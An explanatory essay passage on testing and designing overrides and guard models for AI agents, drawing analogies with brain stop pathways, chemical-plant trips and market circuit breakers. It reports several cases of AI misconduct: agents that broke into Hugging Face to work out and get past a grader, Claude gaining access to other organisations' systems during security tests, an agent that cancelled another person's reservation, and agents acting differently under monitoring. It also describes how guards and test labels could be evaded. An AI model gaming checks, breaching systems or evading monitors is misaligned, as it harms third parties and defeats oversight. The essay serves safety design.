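Companies can test a guard in three main ways besides replaying old cases. In red-teaming, people try to get dangerous requests or actions past it. In a shadow deployment, the guard scores real work without blocking anything. A company can also plant known dangerous actions among the real ones and count how many the guard stops.

| Method | What it measures well | What it can miss |
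|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Weaknesses that a determined person can find | How often the guard fails in ordinary work |
| Shadow deployment | False stops on real work | Dangerous actions that nobody recognises |
| Planted cases | Whether the whole chain works today | Dangers that nobody thought to plant |

Red-teaming is the best of these for finding out what an attacker could do, but its success rate is hard to interpret. Testers found a single serious weakness in Constitutional Classifiers++, and that result depends on their skill and how long they tried as well as on the system itself.

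A shadow deployment measures the rate of false stops precisely. In 30 days, the agent in the running example would take 300,000 actions, and the guard would wrongly flag about 1,200, enough to measure the rate to within about 6 percent of its value. The same month would contain about 300 dangerous actions, the number needed under the 3/n rule. But the guard would miss about 51 of them, and a reviewer would have to find those among nearly 299,000 unflagged actions. The company also needs another safeguard during the trial because the shadow guard stops nothing.

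Real use can reveal problems that pre-release tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

Searching the records afterwards can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

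The second search found the four known incidents, which is reassuring but only a small test. As with the four trading halts, a search that missed half of such incidents could still have found all four. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones. AISI had this problem with a monitor for cheating in tests. It estimated the monitor's miss rate using examples that people had identified by hand, and treated the number of detected cases as a lower bound on the true number.

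Planting test cases is the closest equivalent to an industrial plant's proof test. Each day, the company's software could send ten commands known to be dangerous directly to the guard, mixed in with the agent's real ones, then discard them whatever the guard decided. After 30 days the company would have 300 results, without anyone searching for misses and without the agent knowing.

Planted cases would also show the company within half a day that a guard had stopped working. A guard that misses 17 percent of such cases would miss five in a row only about once in 7,000 times, so five straight misses would almost certainly mean that something had broken or that someone had switched the guard off.

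If the guard could read the label that marks a command as a test, it might treat test commands differently. If the agent could copy the label, or if the software stayed in test mode afterwards, the test would create a way around the guard, much as the test lever did at Buncefield. The company should therefore keep the labels in a separate system and end each test by sending another dangerous command through the normal route, aimed at a disposable copy of the data, and checking that the software blocks it.

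The rest of the override needs tests too. Once a month, the company could revoke a test agent's credentials in the middle of a task and measure how long the agent can still act. It could also restore a snapshot to a spare server and check that the files are complete, since a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they try to restore it.

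## Whether the resemblance is evidence for AI oversight

A company that has tested its own guard has direct evidence of how well the guard works. A designer without test results may rely on the looser argument that AI agents probably need something that can stop the main decision-maker, because brains, chemical plants and stock exchanges all have one.

Biologists use this kind of reasoning. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a retina, but their last common ancestor had nothing so elaborate. The two lines evolved the design separately, which biologists call convergence, and this suggests that the design is a good way to see. The bones in a bat's wing also match those in a human arm, but only because both animals inherited them from the same ancestor.

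Overrides are a case of convergence only if they arose separately in response to the same problem. The four systems also have to be a fair sample, because anyone looking for four similar things can find them.

### A borrowed name for an older idea

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when it exceeds what the system can carry. After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, recommended "circuit breaker mechanisms" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. The CFTC's glossary lists this as the first known use of the term for markets. In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues gave the same name to a training method that disrupts a language model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. The interruption comes from within the model, so the method has little in common with a trading halt except the name.

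Markets used this mechanism long before anyone built the electrical circuit breaker it is now named after. In a 1990 history for the Chicago Fed, James Moser traces the earliest price limit to the Dojima rice exchange in early 18th-century Japan. If the average futures price over three days moved too far from the current price of rice, all the contracts in that market ended.

AI researchers have borrowed safety concepts as well as names from other fields. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, take one of their main concepts from automated driving. This is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system has approval to run. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, call for "defence in depth", a long-standing principle of nuclear safety. If researchers give an AI agent an override because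 chemical plants have one, the agent's override is no further evidence that the plants' design was right.

The brain's stop pathway evolved independently of engineering, but it counts as only one case across species because rats, monkeys and humans inherited their basal ganglia from a common ancestor. Even the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, has most of the same nuclei. Experiments on stopping in rats therefore help explain the human brain, but they aren't evidence that evolution arrived at the same design twice.

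### What each override is for

The best argument that these systems share a problem is that a fast, capable controller is hard to verify, while a check on it can be simple. A controller with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible input combinations. A safety trip that reads two switches has only four, so an engineer can test them all. The Simplex architecture relies on the same difference in how hard the two are to verify.

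This argument would hold even if no brain or market had an override. But it supports simple checks, such as a limit on how many rows a command may delete, more than it supports guard models. A guard model takes ordinary language as input, and nobody can list all the possible inputs, so nobody can test them all.

| Override | Where it came from | What it mainly deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Stop pathway | Evolution, once for all vertebrates | News that arrives after the brain has chosen a movement |
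| Safety instrumented system | Engineering | A control failure that lets pressure or temperature rise |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Older price limits, then the 1987 crash | More selling than the market can handle |
| Guard model | Partly safety engineering | An action that the user didn't authorise |

The problems in the table only partly overlap. Moser describes circuit breakers as protection for systems with limited capacity. A trading halt could be useful even if every trader were making sound decisions, because the exchange and the banks still have to process the orders.

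Politics also influenced the market rules. In 1917, the US government asked for a limit on daily price changes in cotton futures, and Moser found no record that prices ever reached it. The Chicago Board of Trade made its limits permanent in the 1930s to avoid stricter regulation. Moser concludes that exchanges would probably not have adopted price limits without the threat of stricter regulation. If so, the resemblance between price limits and plant trips is weaker evidence that the two solve the same problem.

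### A sample chosen to fit

The four systems were chosen for this comparison because they have overrides. Suppose a designer wants to test the idea that complex controllers need overrides. If a system is twice as likely to have an override when the idea is true as when it is false, each randomly chosen system that has one doubles the odds in favour of the idea, and four independent cases multiply the odds by 16. But systems chosen for having overrides would have them whether or not the idea is true, so these four leave the odds unchanged.

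A fair sample would include systems that people made safe in other ways. One is inherently safer design, in which engineers try to remove a hazard before they add protection against it. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz summed up the approach in 1978 as "What you don't have, can't leak." The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, began in a tank where the plant stored methyl isocyanate, a toxic ingredient, for later use. Some other plants used the chemical as they made it. Bayer's plant in Institute, West Virginia, also stored it, until the company decided in 2011 to stop making it there. A study of trips would miss a hazard removed this way, because a plant without the tank doesn't need a trip for it.

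According to Moser, futures exchanges dropped limits for stock indexes and foreign currencies in the early 1980s. The stock-index limits came back after the 1987 crash, so the earlier removal does little to show that markets don't need limits.

For AI, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to reduce the hazard itself. Developers can limit a system's knowledge to one field, narrow the range of actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead.

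The company in the running example could do something similar with permissions. Suppose six of the ten dangerous actions a day need write access to the production database. If the agent can do its work without write access, the company can remove that permission, leaving four dangerous actions a day. The guard would then miss about 4 × 0.17 ≈ 0.7 a day, compared with 1.7 now. Halving the guard's miss rate instead would leave 0.85 missed actions a day.

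Perez studied a broader sample from a public database of AI incidents. He had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents and kept 1,213. In about 80 percent of those, nobody and nothing had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but absent, incidents involving AI agents and physical machines mostly lacked a technical means of stopping the system. In incidents involving harms such as fraud, somebody usually had the means but no clear authority to use them.

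This sample has the opposite bias. The database collects cases of harm, so it will usually leave out systems that an override stopped in time. It can show that overrides were missing when harm occurred, but not how much safer a system with a working override would be.

### Does the brain have a separate veto?

The brain's override is the only one of the four that nobody designed, so the case for convergence depends heavily on it. But recent experiments have made it harder to identify a separate part of the brain that does the stopping.

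In *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain*, Zhou, Sajid and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,030 neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, the supposed brake, as five mice moved around. About 28 percent of the neurons became sharply active when a mouse started to move, which would be odd if the nucleus were only a brake.

The same group then activated the nucleus with light, in *The Subthalamic Nucleus Controls Action Timing under Threat* (2026). When a tone sounded, a mouse had seven seconds to avoid a mild electric shock by crossing to the other half of a box. On some trials, a second tone sounded when the mouse was about a third of the way across, and the mouse had to stop or get a shock for crossing. The mice learned to stop reliably, but when the light activated the nucleus at 40 to 66 pulses a second, they failed to stop on 97.3 percent of those trials.

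In the classical account, activating the nucleus should have stopped the mice. Rapid pulses also made untrained mice cross, so the effect didn't depend on training. The mice didn't seem to be fleeing something unpleasant, because they didn't learn to avoid the stimulation.

The experiment doesn't settle what the nucleus does in an ordinary stop. The light came on with the first tone and drove the neurons in an artificial rhythm, while a natural stop may depend on a short burst at the right moment. Other researchers have suppressed movement in rodents by activating the same nucleus. Zhou and colleagues also note that weak electrical stimulation of the nucleus in rats can reduce activity in one of the output nuclei that hold movement back. Their light may have had the same effect, making movement easier. Kumar (2026), the editor who reviewed the study, describes the new roles only as potential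 in *Newly Identified Roles For the Subthalamic Nucleus*.

Some reviews treat stopping as part of choosing. In *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) describe evidence from humans that the subthalamic nucleus delays actions, giving people more time to deliberate. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* suggests that the nucleus halts one action so that the brain can switch to another.

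Giossi and colleagues give a larger role to the neurons that run from the external pallidus back to the striatum. In rats, these neurons respond strongly to a stop signal, and activating them in mice strongly inhibits movement. In their view, no pathway in the circuit is fully independent.

The brain is therefore good evidence that an animal needs to be able to cancel an action quickly, but weak evidence that this requires a separate mechanism. A designer could even take it as support for training the agent itself to hesitate. The agents in DMAIC-Bench seldom stopped when a check failed, which is better evidence of how well such training works at present.

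### When a barrier causes the accident

An override can also add danger. In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. An extra safety device makes this worse if it adds new interactions. Perrow's examples included the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers had added zirconium plates as a precaution in case the fuel melted. In 1966, a piece of zirconium came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

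Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to treating every accident as a chain of failures that one more barrier could interrupt, because in some accidents every part did what its designers had specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed this way in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors seem to have registered the jolt as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. More sensors of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because they would have registered the same jolt.

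Researchers at Berkeley replied to Perrow by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They attributed this partly to backup equipment and people checking one another's work. Other critics say that nobody can measure complexity and coupling well enough to test Perrow's theory. Leveson is also less pessimistic than Perrow and thinks engineers can prevent many such accidents by asking how each control action could be unsafe.

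Her method looks for four kinds of problem, and a guard model can have all of them:

- The guard doesn't stop an action when it should, such as an unauthorised deletion.
- It stops an action that was needed, such as the command that brings a website back online.
- It acts at the wrong time, such as halfway through a database migration.
- The stop lasts too long, and the agent misses a scheduled backup.

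A miss rate measures only the first kind. A false-stop rate measures part of the second, but it gives a blocked repair the same weight as a blocked spelling correction.

The objections are strongest against adding barriers without working out what they might do. Engineers could calculate that the trip on the pressure vessel still prevented about ten times as much risk as its false stops added. Perez accepts that failures are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, but concludes that the law should require ways to stop an agent at several points. Because these may fail too, he also wants measures to contain and repair the harm.

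### What is different about an AI agent

Perez points out that a train resists its brakes only through momentum. An AI agent can form an idea of how its override works and act on that idea. Traders do this too, as the magnet effect shows, but the agent's idea may be wrong.

Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had found a shortcut to the answers in a security test. Lu and Bengio report that the agents expected the automated grader to inspect their activity records and reject answers obtained this way. They broke into Hugging Face, causing real damage, mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could get around this check. The grader checked only whether each answer was correct and did not inspect their records.

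Penalties may not solve this. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can make disobeying a shutdown command unacceptable in every case. If an agent loses 1,000 points for disobeying, it still gains by disobeying to complete a task worth 1,001. The designer would have to rank obedience above every possible reward. The proof concerns idealised agents that consistently pursue the highest score, which a language model may not do, but it is another reason to put the stop outside the agent.

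An AI agent's danger also depends more on what its actions mean. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. Cancelling a reservation is a routine command, and it was harmful here only because the reservation belonged to someone else.

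The guard and the agent can also misunderstand the same sentence, and using a guard from another developer may not fully prevent this. Bensalem and colleagues warn that leading language models share much of their training data, so they will probably still make some of the same errors.

### Proposals for layered assurance

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They give the example of a care-home robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets off, the first layer can check whether the plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The second checks current conditions and blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors the robot as it moves and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

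For a coding agent, the first layer could check whether the user requested a deletion. The second could check whether the target is the production database or a test copy, and the third could stop a command that deletes more rows than expected.

These layers aren't backups for one another. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that each layer does its job, then

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers works 99 percent of the time, the system could fail up to 3 percent of the time, because a failure in any one layer can make the whole system fail. Three independent backups with the same failure rate would all fail together only once in a million times.

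Shared errors also affect the two arrangements differently. If all three layers failed on the same 1 percent of plans, the layered system would fail on one plan in 100 instead of three. With backups, the same shared flaw would raise the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100. A company that describes its safeguards as "three layers" should therefore say whether each covers a different danger or all three cover the same one.

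The formula is only as accurate as the probabilities put into it, and Bensalem and colleagues admit that these are hard to estimate. An agent's steps aren't independent trials, because each depends on the earlier ones, and the company has to measure the probabilities again whenever it changes the model. The researchers argue for their proposal with illustrative numbers and haven't tested it on a working agent.

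Whether an agent needs three layers also depends partly on how a layer is defined, since one guard could run at three different moments. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a guard would contain the three layers. That is reasonable, but it means their argument is mainly about when to check and is weaker as a case for buying three separate products.

Three checks in a row take time, so Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that plan slowly enough to wait. Some researchers would rather train the model itself to be safe. Bensalem and colleagues see training as a useful addition but doubt that it can replace certifiable outside checks. They do not fully answer the objection that a layer could achieve perfect safety by blocking everything.

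Lu and Bengio also propose several layers, but with a different kind of model as the guard. This model, which Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI, would estimate what is likely to happen without pursuing goals of its own. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chances that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt a service or create a new weakness. Ordinary software would then let the agent proceed only if those estimates fell within set limits.

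Developers would train the predictor to match the evidence, with no reward for what its predictions cause people to do. This should reduce the incentive to make predictions that mislead people or favor the agent. But the predictions could still be wrong even without that incentive. If the predictor also misclassified the production database as a test copy, it would predict that deleting the database was safe.

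Lu and Bengio also suggest a silent monitor, because an agent may behave differently when it detects monitoring. The monitor would receive a copy of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and report to people by a separate route. It would not query the agent, change the agent's inputs or write to any storage that the agent can reach. It couldn't block anything, but people could use it to discover what the guard had missed.

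Perrow's objection applies to all these additions, since each can interact with the others in ways nobody expects. The company in the running example could test a new layer by adding it to a random half of its agent's sessions for a month, with the existing guard running in both halves. It should count the harm from both blocked repairs and missed stops. At 1.7 missed stops a day, each half would have only about 25 in the month without the new layer, and chance could easily produce a gap of 14 between the halves. The trial would reliably detect a benefit only if the new layer prevented well over half of the dangerous actions that now get through.
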